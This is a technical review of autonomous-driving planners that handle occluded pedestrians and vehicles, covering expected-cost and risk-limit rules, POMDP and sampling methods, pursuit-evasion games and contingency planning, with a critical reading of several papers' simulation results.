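The test needs a lot of data when the event is rare. Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 gaps a 0.001 probability of being occupied, and all of them turn out to be empty. If the true rate were three times as high, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding them all empty. To measure a rate of one in a thousand to within about 20%, a developer would need around 100 occupied gaps, which means observing about 100,000 gaps in total. Fifty frames of the same van count as one gap, because a person hidden behind it in one frame is there in nearly all the others.

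Average error scores barely distinguish an accurate occupancy estimate from one that treats every hidden area as empty. If one gap in 1,000 is occupied, predicting a probability of 0 every time gives a mean squared error of 0.001, and predicting the correct rate gives 0.000999. But a planner given the prediction of 0 would never slow down for a gap.

Predictions are easier to test when researchers know where the agent is. *FloCOS* (2026) predicts the area that a chosen vehicle will cover. It uses one set of recordings for calibration and 1,000 others to check how often the predicted area contains the vehicle's true path. The same test for hidden agents would need recordings that show who, if anyone, was behind each obstacle.

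### When the visible driver is wrong

A driver's behavior is evidence about a hidden area only if the driver notices what is in it. In the braking example, suppose only half of drivers notice a pedestrian and the rest behave as if the area were free. The probability of braking when a pedestrian is there falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Seeing the driver brake then raises the probability that a pedestrian is there from 0.05 to 0.16, instead of 0.24. If the driver carries on, that probability falls to 0.037 instead of 0.023, so a planner that assumed all drivers were attentive would underestimate it by more than a third.

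Several drivers can make the error worse. If three drivers pass without braking and the software treats each as independent evidence, the probability that the hidden area is occupied drops from 5% to about 0.5%. But if the same lorry blocks all three drivers' views, their behaviour is not evidence about the area, and the probability should stay at 5%. Itkina and colleagues assume that each driver has a clear view of the area ahead, and their software combines the drivers' evidence as if it were independent. The same error can occur when drivers brake. One driver braking raises the probability from 5% to 24%, and a second braking independently would raise it to 65%. If the second brakes only because the first did, the probability should stay at 24%.

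Wrong inferences about a hidden area matter most when the ego vehicle uses another driver's behaviour as a reason to go. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) includes two junctions where a building blocks the ego vehicle's view. At the first, a car on the main road slows to a rolling stop. The ego vehicle infers that another car is coming from behind the building and gives way. If the inference is wrong, the ego vehicle loses a few seconds. At the second, a car on the main road has been stopped for some time. The ego vehicle infers that a hidden vehicle is blocking that car, and turns into the gap in front of it. If the driver had stopped to read a message instead, there might be nothing blocking the road behind the building, and a car could be approaching along it at full speed.

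## Choosing actions by expected cost or a risk limit

A planner with a good estimate of how likely a hidden area is to be occupied still needs a rule for how much delay to accept. One option is to assign a numerical cost to a collision and choose the action with the lowest expected cost.

At the hill crest, a car doing 15 m/s would hit a stationary car just out of view, while a car doing 11.3 m/s could stop. Driving 50 m takes 3.3 s at the higher speed and 4.4 s at the lower one, so slowing down costs about 1.1 s. Let p be the probability that a stationary car is there, and C the cost of hitting it, measured in seconds of delay. Slowing down pays if

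pC > 1.1, or p > 1.1/C

If C is a million seconds, slowing is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 1.1 in a million. That value of C is an assumed round number. It equals less than twelve days, and at £10 an hour it is worth under £3,000, which is arguably far too little for a crash at 37 km/h. If C is ten million seconds, the threshold drops to 1.1 in ten million.

The planner can also choose a speed between the two, because a slower impact does less harm. Suppose harm grows with the square of the impact speed, and a crash at full speed still counts as a million seconds. The best speed then stays at 15 m/s until the probability reaches about 0.7 in a million, and falls to about 13 m/s at 1.1 in a million and 11.3 m/s at about 1.7 in a million.

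### A POMDP for a pedestrian who may not exist

The crest calculation covers a single decision, but a car approaching a parked van makes a new decision several times a second. Each one affects what the car can see next and how hard it may have to brake. A POMDP models the whole sequence of decisions. Two early papers that use this approach are *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) and *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019).

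| Part of the model | Thornton | Schratter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States | Car's speed and distance along its path; whether a pedestrian is crossing | Car's speed and position in its lane; pedestrian's position, speed and direction |
| Actions | Drive at 0% to 100% of the desired speed | Accelerate at 1 m/s², hold speed, or brake at 1, 2 or 4 m/s²; move sideways within the lane |
| How the pedestrian moves | Stands still on the crossing | May appear with a set probability; accelerates at random, up to 2 m/s |
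| Observations | How much of the road is hidden; whether the sensors detect a pedestrian | Slightly inaccurate measurements of a visible pedestrian; nothing from a hidden one |
| Rewards | +100 for finishing the route, −50 for failing to give way, −5 for exceeding 6 m/s with no pedestrian in view | Penalties for collisions, for straying from 50 km/h or the lane centre, and for braking or steering |

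The planner starts with a belief b over the states s. After taking action a and receiving observation z, it computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = η × O(z | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, O is the probability of observing z in the new state, and η rescales the results so they add to 1. In the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the van, T splits the initial probability of 0.2 into 0.14 for a pedestrian who is still hidden after one second and 0.06 for one on the road. If the road is empty, O removes the 0.06, and rescaling the rest gives the same 0.15 as before.

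A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

where γ is slightly less than 1, so that later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.95, a collision ten steps ahead counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

Finding the best policy exactly is usually impractical. Thornton, and Schratter and colleagues, use an approximation called QMDP, which scores each action as if the planner will know the true state after one more step, then averages the scores over the belief. This makes the problem manageable, but it assigns no value to moving to get a better view. It can also make late braking look safer than it is, because the calculation assumes the car is about to find out whether anyone is there.

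### Early planners for hidden crossings

Thornton simulated a car that had to steer round a large vehicle parked in front of a crossing. With a pedestrian hidden behind the vehicle, the POMDP planner slowed the car to about 2 m/s. At that speed the steering controller planned over too short a distance to find a path round the vehicle, so the car got stuck. Thornton calls this too conservative. With a simpler rule that set the speed according to how much of the road was hidden, the car got past the vehicle but narrowly missed the pedestrian.

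Schratter and colleagues used about 1.5 million discrete states and computed the policy in advance. While a parked vehicle blocked the view, the planner assigned equal probability to every position where a pedestrian could be. They paired the planner with an emergency system that braked at up to 10 m/s² when a collision was otherwise unavoidable. The tests used Euro NCAP's pedestrian scenarios with extra impact points, plus three scenarios that required no braking.

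| | Emergency braking only | POMDP only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency stops | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| Mean speed | 43.5 km/h | 30.2 km/h | 32.7 km/h |

With emergency braking available, the planner could pass the parked vehicle faster, but in four cases the car depended on very hard braking. Occlusion caused only part of the lost speed, since the POMDP planner also slowed for visible pedestrians who were not in danger. The zero-collision results should be read with some caution because Schratter and colleagues tuned the rewards on these same scenarios and picked the fastest settings that produced no collisions. They found that the assumed probability of a pedestrian appearing strongly affected both speed and collisions.

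When there are several pedestrians, their planner scores each action against each pedestrian separately and keeps the worst score. This can miss risks that add up. If ten hiding places each carried a 0.2 in a million chance of a collision, none would reach the 1.1 in a million threshold from the crest example, but their combined chance would exceed it.

In 2021, Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues, in *Improved Occlusion Scenario Coverage with a POMDP-based Behavior Planner*, addressed the deadlock that worst-case assumptions can cause. Their planner puts phantom vehicles and pedestrians at the edges of the visible area, but each appears only with probability

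P = min(K(D − d)/D + u/L, 1)

K is a base probability for the type of place, such as a crossing or bus stop, and d is the phantom's distance from that place. The first term falls to zero at distance D. In the second term, u is the length of road or path that comes into view during a planning step, and L is the length expected to contain one road user. For example, with K = 0.2, D = 20 m, d = 5 m, u = 2 m and L = 40 m, the probability is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

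In simulations of an occluded crossing, a bus stop and a left turn behind a truck, a version that assumed phantom road users would always appear froze at the crossing and the bus stop. The probabilistic version crept forward until it could see, gave way to the pedestrians and then drove on. It also hesitated less at the left turn.

These were individual runs in a proprietary simulator, so they show that the method can break a deadlock but give no collision rate. Zhang and colleagues chose the reward weights by trying them in simulation. The penalty is 100,000 for a collision with a real road user, 10,000 for a collision with a phantom, and 200 per step for every m/s below the desired speed. If the desired speed is 8 m/s and a step lasts half a second, standing still adds a penalty of 1,600 per step. A real collision therefore carries the same penalty as about 31 s of standing still, compared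 with the million seconds assumed at the crest. With these weights, a 1% chance of hitting a real person has an expected penalty of 1,000, less than the 1,600 for waiting another half second. Such weights may produce sensible driving in the tested scenes, but they are a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable.

### How sampling misses rare events

Zhang and colleagues' planner computes its plan while the car is driving. It builds a tree that branches for every action the car could take and every observation that could follow. With 3 actions, 10 possible observations and 10 steps, a full tree has 30¹⁰ paths, or about 590 trillion. Fast solvers sample instead of searching every path. *DESPOT* (2016) describes a widely used solver that draws a limited number of scenarios at random and considers only the observations that occur in them. With 500 scenarios, the same tree has at most about 30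 million paths.

The saving makes the planner less accurate about rare events. If one hidden area in 1,000 contains a pedestrian, all 500 scenarios will be free of pedestrians about 61% of the time. At the crest's break-even probability of 1.1 in a million, all 500 will be free of hazards 99.95% of the time, and the planner will calculate no benefit from slowing down. In the remaining cases, one scenario in 500 will contain the hazard, so the planner will overestimate its probability by a factor of about 1,800 and may brake sharply. The planner would need about 900,000 scenarios to include the hazard once on average.

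Luo, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, use hitting a pedestrian as their example of an event with low probability but severe consequences. Their solution is to sample dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and then correct for this with weights. If p(s) is the true probability of scenario s and q(s) is the probability of sampling it, the planner multiplies the scenario's result by

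w(s) = p(s)/q(s)

Suppose half of the 500 scenarios at the crest contain a stationary car. Each of those 250 gets a weight of 0.0000022. If they all end in a collision, and each collision is assigned a cost of a million seconds, the estimated cost is 250 × 0.0000022 × 1,000,000 / 500 = 1.1 s, which is correct. The planner now gets a similar estimate every time, whereas before it nearly always got zero and occasionally got a huge cost.

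Luo and colleagues prove that this keeps the original solver's theoretical guarantee, and they report large improvements on suitable tasks. Choosing which scenarios to oversample can take detailed knowledge of the task, so they also offer a way to learn which ones to choose in advance. Oversampling does not correct a wrong value of p.

Schratter and colleagues' planner avoids the sampling problem because it computes its policy in advance from all the transitions in the model, including unlikely ones, but its table of states grows quickly with each additional road user or road feature.

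### Active inference

Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, model how human drivers balance progress and caution. Several of them work at Waymo. They use active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience in which a single quantity, called expected free energy, covers both reaching a goal and gathering information. For each possible sequence of actions, the model computes

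G = −E[log P(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s))]

and chooses the sequence with the lowest G. In the first term, P(o) describes which observations o the driver prefers, such as travelling near the speed limit and avoiding a conflict. This term works much like a POMDP's rewards. The second term measures how much the observations are expected to change the driver's belief about the state s, from Q(s) to Q(s | o). The model therefore favours actions that reveal something new.

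In the simulations, a car travelled at 10 m/s towards a large object that might be hiding a pedestrian. When the model assigned a 20% probability to someone being there, it slowed the car, then sped up once the road was visibly empty. At 0%, it kept the car's speed constant. When the model could also move the car sideways, it shifted left, which brought the area behind the object into view about a second earlier. It did not shift when the probability was 0%.

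The information term measures uncertainty, not danger. For an observation that settles a yes-or-no question, the term equals 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely, 0.50 when one has a probability of 20%, and only about 0.000015 when one has a probability of one in a million. With the same probabilities, it has the same value whether the question is about a pedestrian or an empty parking space. For rare hazards, most of the caution therefore has to come from the preference for avoiding a conflict.

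Engström and colleagues set the parameters by hand in these simulations, which illustrate the theory. They assumed a single pedestrian, at a known spot, who would always step out if present. They did not compare the hidden-pedestrian results with published findings on human behaviour, though they did so for a separate simulation of drivers glancing away from the road.

In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) turned the idea into a planner for an automated car. The planner represents its belief with many weighted particles. Each particle is a guess about whether a pedestrian exists and, if so, where they are and how they are moving.

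A standard version of this method can rule out a hidden pedestrian while the hiding place is still out of sight. Many particles predict that the pedestrian will soon walk into view, and they lose weight when nobody appears. The belief that a pedestrian is there can then fall to zero. In one simulation, the car then sped up and hit the pedestrian. Chen and colleagues prevent this early drop in belief with a rule called Conditional Reset. If nobody has appeared and a particle's original hiding place is still hidden, the planner moves the imagined pedestrian back there and leaves the particle's weight unchanged.

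This discards evidence that would be useful if pedestrians stepped out at random, as in the van example. It makes more sense in these simulations because the pedestrian starts moving only when the car comes within 10 to 25 m, and until then an empty road gives no evidence about whether someone is waiting.

A second addition, Hypothesis Injection, makes some of the imagined pedestrians surge forward, reverse or freeze while the planner compares possible actions, but doesn't change the planner's belief about the real scene. The share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 9.5% without these movements to 5.3% with them in 30% of particles and 2.3% with them in 80%. At 80%, successful runs took about 1.2 s longer than without them.

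Chen and colleagues ran 600 simulations for each setting, divided equally among five kinds of difficult pedestrian, such as one who turns back halfway or one who rushes out late. A planner that reacted only to visible pedestrians collided in 82.2% of runs. One that always slowed to a fixed speed near the obstacle collided in 41.3%, and one trained by reinforcement learning in 27.5%. The new planner's 5.3% was much lower, but it depended on the initial belief that a pedestrian existed:

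| Initial belief | Collisions | Average time in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

A pedestrian was present in every run, so the experiment does not measure how much time the car would lose at obstacles with no one behind them. The experiment also raises doubts about how the planner would perform with an accurate belief. If one obstacle in five hid a pedestrian like these, the correct initial belief would be 0.2, and the car would hit a pedestrian at about 6% of all obstacles (0.2 × 29.3%). The low collision rate in the main results therefore came partly from a belief that would be far too high on most streets. Chen and colleagues suggest that a vision-language model could set the belief for each scene, and acknowledge that their method offers no formal safety guarantee.

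### Limiting the probability of a collision

Developers who do not want to assign a numerical penalty to a collision can instead set a risk limit, the highest probability of collision the planner may accept. The planner then makes as much progress as it can within that limit.

The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose the risk limit at the crest is 10 in a million and the chance of a stationary car is 5 in a million. The car may keep its speed under the risk limit, but the expected-cost rule would slow it down, because a delay of 1.1 s would avoid an expected loss of 5 s at the earlier valuation. If the chance were 11 in a million, the car would have to slow down under the risk limit, however long the delay.

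Wang and colleagues built a controller of this kind in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*. Its requirement is

P(S) ≥ 1 − ε

where S means that the car stays safe at every step over a chosen period, and ε is the risk limit. The period in their experiments was 10 s. The limit applies afresh to each such period, so the risk over a whole journey can be much higher.

To check the requirement, the researchers first simulate the car many times from each combination of position and speed. In each run, the car uses ordinary cruise control until it sees a pedestrian and then brakes. The share of runs without a collision gives the safety probability, Ψ, for that starting point. They store the results in a table for the controller to use while driving.

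The next step is to convert the risk limit into a limit on acceleration. The safety probability changes as the car moves forward and as its speed changes. If x is the car's position, v its speed and u its acceleration, the controller requires

(∂Ψ/∂v)u + (∂Ψ/∂x)v ≥ −α(Ψ − (1 − ε))

The left side is the rate at which the safety probability is changing. The probability may fall while it is above 1 − ε, but more slowly as it gets closer to that limit, and it must rise if it is below. The constant α, which was 0.2 in the main experiments, sets how fast it may fall or must rise. Everything except u comes from the table or the car's own measurements, so the condition is a linear limit on acceleration. The controller picks the permitted acceleration closest to the one cruise control would have chosen.

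For example, suppose ε is 0.1, the car is travelling at 6 m/s and its safety probability is 0.88. Each metre forward lowers the probability by 0.01, and each extra m/s lowers it by 0.05. The condition becomes

−0.05u − 0.06 ≥ 0.004

so u must be −1.28 m/s² or lower, which means braking at 1.28 m/s² or harder.

Wang and colleagues prove that the safety probability stays at or above 1 − ε if it starts there and the controller meets this condition at every step. They don't prove that an acceleration meeting the condition always exists. If none does, they suggest relaxing ε or α, which weakens the guarantee. The proof also doesn't fully cover their published algorithm, which applies the condition only once the safety probability has fallen to 1 − ε or below. In the example, the condition would already require braking at 1 m/s² when the probability was 0.95, but the algorithm would still be using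 cruise control.

### Testing the risk limit

Wang and colleagues tested their controller in the CARLA simulator, at a junction where a parked truck hid pedestrians who walked across at 1 m/s. They compared it with five others. The worst-case controller braked for a quarter of a second whenever the estimated risk was above zero. Another always stopped at the junction before crossing. The others were the reachable-set planner from Firoozi and colleagues, a trained neural network called TransFuser, and cruise control with emergency braking. Each cell in the table gives the share of runs without a collision, followed by the travel time.

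| Controller | Start 180 m away at 2 m/s (ε = 0.10) | Start 120 m away at 6 m/s (ε = 0.05) | Start 60 m away at 2 m/s (ε = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | 0.98, 26.9 s | 0.98, 23.5 s | 1.00, 11.2 s |
| Worst-case | 1.00, 55.5 s | 0.98, 31.4 s | 0.98, 22.6 s |
| Always stops | 0.96, 34.6 s | 0.96, 28.8 s | 0.98, 25.3 s |
| Reachable sets | 0.94, 38.3 s | 0.90, 29.2 s | 0.82, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser | 0.53, 33.8 s | 0.70, 19.1 s | 0.80, 8.3 s |
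| Cruise control | 1.00, 32.7 s | 0.74, 9.3 s | 0.90, 14.9 s |

From the first start, the risk-limit controller took less than half as long as the worst-case one, with a safety score of 0.98 against 1.00. But cruise control, the fastest controller to score 1.00 from that start, took 32.7 s, only about 6 s longer than the risk-limit controller. Cruise control's results probably reflect its speed. It averaged about 5.5 m/s from the first start, where it had no collisions, and about 13 m/s from the second, where it crashed in a quarter of runs. A better test would have included cruise control at several fixed speeds, to show whether adjusting speed to the risk works better than driving a bit slower.

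With 50 trials per setting, scores of 0.98 and 1.00 differ by a single collision. At 95% confidence, one collision in 50 trials is compatible with a true collision rate between about 0.05% and 11%, and no collisions is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. The trials therefore cannot confirm that the controller met its 5% limit. TransFuser's score of 0.53 is impossible with 50 trials, so either the number of runs was different or the figure is wrong. In a separate test of α, scores ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 with no steady trend, although Wang and colleagues say that higher values made the car safer.

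The comparison with reachable sets is also weak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the reachable-set planner had some of its collisions because it used an inaccurate model of how the car moves. The planner's guarantee depends on that model, so its low scores are little evidence of how it would perform with an accurate one. The worst-case controller is not a fair substitute for this planner, because it braked as hard for tiny risks as for large ones.

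The risk-limit controller had an advantage because its safety table and the test runs used the same distribution of pedestrian waiting times. The first pedestrian set off after a random wait of up to 10 s. Wang and colleagues also tried a second distribution and a case with no pedestrians, and the controller drove differently in each. They did not test a controller whose table assumed the wrong distribution, which would often happen on a real street.

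Risk limits of 5% and 10% are also far too high for real roads. A car with a 5% chance of a collision at each junction would have a 40% chance of at least one collision in ten junctions. With a limit of one in a million, the controller would need much more accurate safety probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate each probability by counting collisions in simulated runs, so at such low collision rates they would need millions of runs for every position and speed in the table, unless they used a method such as importance sampling.

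## Planning for what will be seen next

Expected-cost and risk-limit planners need an estimate of how likely a hidden agent is. A planner can also avoid some unnecessary caution without that estimate, because the car will see more of the road before it has to commit to an action.

Suppose a car approaches a junction at 10 m/s and must cross a lane where hidden vehicles may be travelling at up to 15 m/s. It can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 4 m/s², the limits that Zhang and Fisac use, so it can stop before the lane if it brakes at least about 6 m away. From that point it has to travel about 16 m to clear the lane, which takes 1.3 s at full acceleration. A hidden vehicle covers at most 19 m in that time. The crossing is therefore safe if the car sees 19 m of empty lane at its last chance to stop.

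Two seconds earlier, the car is 26 m from the lane. To find one trajectory across the junction that avoids the whole reachable set, a planner must now allow for 3.3 s of hidden movement, so it needs to see 49 m of empty lane. If it can see only 30 m, it rejects the crossing, even though the car could safely drive on, look again and then decide.

The planner from Orzechowski and colleagues gets some of this benefit. It checks only the next 0.1 s of movement followed by braking, so the car can keep going as long as it can still stop. But the planner doesn't predict what the car will see at the junction, so the car may approach too fast and have to brake hard.

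The car can also respond to whatever emerges. If a hidden vehicle is close, the car can let it pass and cross behind it, and if the vehicle is far away, the car can go first. A planner that avoids the whole reachable set looks for one trajectory that is safe against every hidden movement, but no single trajectory across the junction works in both cases. Safety requires only that the car has a safe response to each hidden movement and sees the other vehicle in time to use it.

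### A game against a hidden pursuer

Zhang and Fisac express this idea as a game between two players. The ego vehicle is the evader, and the hidden agent is a pursuer that tries to hit it. Real drivers rarely do this, but a car that can escape such a pursuer can also escape any other agent that moves within the same limits. The pursuer can always observe where both players are, while the evader can observe only its own state until the pursuer enters its field of view.

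The game starts with a blind phase. The evader learns only where the pursuer is not, so it has to commit to a trajectory. The pursuer can then choose the starting point and movement that are worst for that trajectory. When the pursuer comes into view, the visible phase begins and both players can react to each other from moment to moment. Mathematicians have studied games like the visible phase since Rufus Isaacs's work at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s.

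The safety of a blind trajectory depends on what could happen once the pursuer appears, so Zhang and Fisac solve the visible phase first. For each state of the ego vehicle, they define a danger zone, D, which contains every pursuer state that the ego vehicle cannot escape, however well it responds. In the junction example, the danger zone is empty while the car can still stop. Just after the car's last chance to stop, the zone extends up to 19 m along the other lane.

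For the blind phase, the forward hidden set, H, contains every state the pursuer could have reached by a given time without coming into view. The calculation resembles the loop that uses past scans to rule out hidden agents, but it runs forward in time, using the views the car would have along its planned trajectory.

Their theorem states that the ego vehicle can guarantee its safety exactly when it has a trajectory that avoids all known obstacles and keeps the two sets apart:

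H(t) ∩ D(t) = ∅ at every time t

The proof has two halves. If the sets overlap at some moment, an unseen pursuer could be in the overlap, where it can force a collision even if the car detects it immediately. If the sets never overlap, any pursuer heading for the danger zone must come into view before it gets there, and the car can then abandon its planned trajectory and escape.

At a hill crest that may hide a stationary car, the danger zone is the autonomous car's stopping distance, and the theorem reduces to the stopping-speed formula. At a junction, the theorem is less restrictive than whole-set avoidance. It allows the planned trajectory to cross ground that a hidden vehicle could reach, provided the autonomous car would see that vehicle early enough.

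Calculating the exact danger zone usually takes too long for a moving car, so the planner tries a short list of evasive manoeuvres instead. For each manoeuvre i, it finds the set Dᵢ of pursuer states that could lead to a collision. A state counts as dangerous only if it defeats every manoeuvre on the list:

D = D₁ ∩ D₂ ∩ … ∩ Dₙ

This can overestimate the danger, because the list may omit a better manoeuvre, but it cannot underestimate the danger. Each manoeuvre must also end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely. Zhang and Fisac accept a state in which the car is entirely within a lane running in the correct direction and is either stationary or at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead.

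The planner predicts future views by assuming that nobody new will emerge. The guarantee holds even if this prediction is wrong, because the planner repeats the check with real observations before each step. If the check fails, the car switches to an evasive manoeuvre that is still available, so poor predictions cause more interruptions but not collisions.

### Tests at a summit, a junction and behind a truck

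Zhang and Fisac compared their planner with one that avoided the whole reachable set, using three scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In the first, the car drove up a 7.2° slope at 30 m/s. At that speed, it needs about 56 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². Both planners allowed for a stationary obstacle beyond the summit. The game-based planner kept a higher speed because it accounted for how much more the car would see as it moved forward.

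The second scenario was a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming lane. The car slowed down, then held its speed. In one run, another vehicle appeared when the car was 8 m from the junction. The car could still have stopped, but the vehicle was outside the danger zone, so the car accelerated through. In another run, the vehicle appeared when the car was 15 m away and would have entered the danger zone if the car had continued. The car stopped, waited for the vehicle to pass and then entered the junction. The comparison planner always froze before the junction because the reachable set of possible hidden traffic grew too quickly over its 3-second horizon.

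In the third scenario, the car started 10 m behind a truck on a two-way road, with both travelling at 12 m/s. It first dropped back to see more of the oncoming lane, then pulled out. It accelerated briefly, then held a steady speed while it checked the road ahead of the truck, so that it could still return to its lane behind the truck. Once it saw enough room, it accelerated and finished overtaking, even though an oncoming vehicle had come into view by then. When the oncoming vehicle appeared earlier, the car slowed and moved back behind the truck. With the comparison planner, the car never left its lane.

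These results show what the method can do, but they come from individual runs with hand-picked arrival times, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every visible vehicle. Also, not every planner that avoids whole reachable sets freezes at a T-junction, since the one from Orzechowski and colleagues could merge onto an empty road.

### More than one hidden agent

The theorem assumes a single pursuer. With two, the car might escape either one alone but not both. For example, a vehicle from the left might force it to brake while another from the right forces it to accelerate. Checking each danger zone separately would miss this conflict.

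Zhang and Fisac therefore let the car plan a response to only one hidden agent in each planning cycle. It must avoid the whole reachable set of every other hidden agent, as older planners do. A car turning across two streams of traffic, each with its own blind spot, could use the game for one stream but might still freeze because of the other.

Zheng and colleagues object that a two-player game undermines safety in dense traffic, where several hidden vehicles may interact with the car at once. The rule for additional agents largely answers this objection, but the car then makes less progress. Zhang and Fisac acknowledge that games with several agents are too hard to solve in real time and suggest building approximate solutions from smaller games.

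### Hoping for an empty road, preparing for a hidden car

Contingency planning allows for future observations without solving a game. The planner chooses the best trajectory for the future it expects, but only if the car keeps a fallback for every other future that the planner's assumptions admit. The 2026 planner from Nyberg and colleagues solves

minimise J(expected future), subject to no collision in any admitted future

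In the expected future, visible traffic moves as predicted and nothing emerges from a blind area. The cost J adds up the car's squared jerk (the rate at which its acceleration changes) and the squared difference between its speed and the target speed. A hidden car therefore affects only which trajectories the planner may choose, not their cost.

The planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles. In the tests, the tree had five levels covering 5 s. The planner tried 128 continuations from each point and kept only the best-scoring branch in each of 32 speed bands at each level. It therefore evaluated up to about 16,500 candidate segments in every planning cycle.

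A segment stays in the tree only if it passes two tests. The "hope" test checks that the segment avoids the predicted positions of visible traffic. The "prepare" test checks that, from the end of the segment, the car could carry out a fallback that avoids every position other road users could reach. In the experiments, the fallback was to brake as hard as possible after a 0.2 s delay.

At the crest, branches that keep to the target speed fail the "prepare" test, so all the remaining branches slow down before reaching it. Since the planner penalizes sudden changes in acceleration, the branch with the lowest total penalty tends to start slowing early and gently.

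As with the planner from Firoozi and colleagues, the safety argument uses induction to show that if the car is safe in one planning cycle, it is also safe in the next. In each cycle, the car takes a new step only if the planner has found a safe fallback to follow that step. Otherwise it follows the old fallback, which is still safe because the earlier reachable sets included whatever has happened since. The argument holds only if the car starts with a safe fallback and the reachable sets include everything that could happen.

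The guarantee depends only on the first step of the plan and its fallback. Further along the tree, the planner assumes that nobody has emerged yet. If somebody does emerge, it makes a new plan within 0.2 s. Nyberg and colleagues therefore suggest that a learned approximation could replace the slow reachable-set checks at later steps without weakening the guarantee.

They compared three versions of the planner at the crest, with and without a stationary car hidden behind it.

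| Planner | Stationary car behind the crest | Empty road |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for hidden agents | Cannot stop in time | Stays close to the target speed |
| The same planner with a safety filter | Brakes hard after about 2 s and just manages to stop | Brakes hard anyway, then accelerates sharply until the filter intervenes again |
| Contingency planner | Slows early and stops in time | Slows early, with no emergency braking |

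The safety filter is a separate check that overrides the planner when a collision with a hidden agent becomes possible. The planner does not account for the filter, so it keeps driving the car into situations where the filter has to intervene. The same problem probably explains some of the unnecessary emergency braking that Orzechowski and colleagues saw in their simulations. Both the filter and the contingency planner prevented the collision, so in this test the contingency planner improved comfort but not safety.

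The test was also very simple. The car moved along a single line and controlled only its speed. Hidden vehicles could stand still or drive away from the car but not towards it, so the test did not cover oncoming traffic on a narrow road. Nyberg and colleagues report speeds and accelerations for the six runs but not travel times.

This kind of contingency planning is stricter than the pursuit-evasion game in one respect, because a single fallback must work against every future the planner allows for, whereas the evader can choose its manoeuvre after seeing the pursuer. The advantage is that the same fallback covers any number of hidden agents.

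### A faster and a slower way through

Zheng and colleagues use "fallback" in a weaker sense. Their planner computes an exploration trajectory, which favours progress, and a more cautious fallback trajectory. Both extend 4 s ahead and share the first 0.5 s, so the car can start moving before the planner has chosen one and can switch between them without a jolt.

Blind areas reduce the fallback trajectory's speed limit more sharply than the exploration trajectory's. The planner uses the simplified reachability method from Park and colleagues, which scores the risk and lowers the speed limit towards a set minimum as the score rises. In the simulations, the exploration limit reached the minimum at a score of 60 and the fallback limit at 40, so at a score of 30 the exploration limit was halfway to the minimum and the fallback limit was three-quarters of the way.

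The fallback is a slower way through the junction and does not have to end in a stop. The scores assume that hidden vehicles drive at a constant speed and stay in their lanes, but a vehicle that accelerates out of a side road could break those assumptions. Unlike the planner from Nyberg and colleagues, this one therefore offers no guarantee against every hidden movement.

Zheng and colleagues simulated a four-way junction with ten other vehicles, where buildings and traffic blocked the view. The car started 50 m before the centre of the junction and had a target speed of 7 m/s.

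| Planner | Collision | Crossing time | Lowest speed | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same planner without occlusion awareness | Yes | – | – | – |
| ST-RHC | No | 17.9 s | 0 m/s | 43 ms |
| Control-Tree | No | 16.4 s | almost 0 m/s | 261 ms |
| Exploration and fallback | No | 12.5 s | 1.6 m/s | 24 ms |

ST-RHC optimises a single trajectory, while Control-Tree plans several branches for different possible situations. The new planner crossed 30% faster than ST-RHC and 24% faster than Control-Tree because it slowed down without stopping. But this comparison covers only one arrangement of traffic. In a separate test of how long the two trajectories should stay together, Zheng and colleagues ran ten trials for each setting, and the crossing took 12.5 s every time. These trials show that the software gives consistent results, but they provide little evidence about how it would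 perform in other traffic.

The real-world tests took place on a model junction with lanes 37.5 cm wide. A robot 38 cm long approached at about 0.5 m/s, slowed to about 0.3 m/s near the blind corners and then sped up to cross. Three other robots acted as hidden traffic. A motion-capture system tracked all the robots, so the experiment did not test whether the robot's own sensors could detect the others in time. A small onboard computer ran the planner with an average computing time of 27 ms.

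For the robot test, the paper lists a risk threshold of 4.5 for the exploration trajectory and 6 for the fallback, whereas in the simulations the fallback had the lower threshold. If the robot test's numbers are correct, its fallback had the looser speed limit.

### Moving to see more

All these planners predict how the view will change. Planners that use active perception also choose movements partly for the view they provide. The overtaking scenario shows why this can help.

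Suppose a car follows a truck at a distance r on a straight road and wants to see along the oncoming lane. The car's sensor is a distance a inside the line of the truck's left side, and the middle of the oncoming lane is a distance b outside it. The line of sight past the truck's rear corner reaches the middle of the oncoming lane at a distance of

r(1 + b/a)

For a truck 2.5 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, b is 2.25 m. If the sensor is also in the middle of the lane, a is 1.25 m.

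| Position of the car | View when 10 m behind the truck | View when 20 m behind the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 28 m | 56 m |
| 0.75 m to the left, still in the lane | 55 m | 110 m |

Dropping back 10 m doubles the view, and so, almost exactly, does moving 0.75 m to the left. Together they nearly quadruple it.

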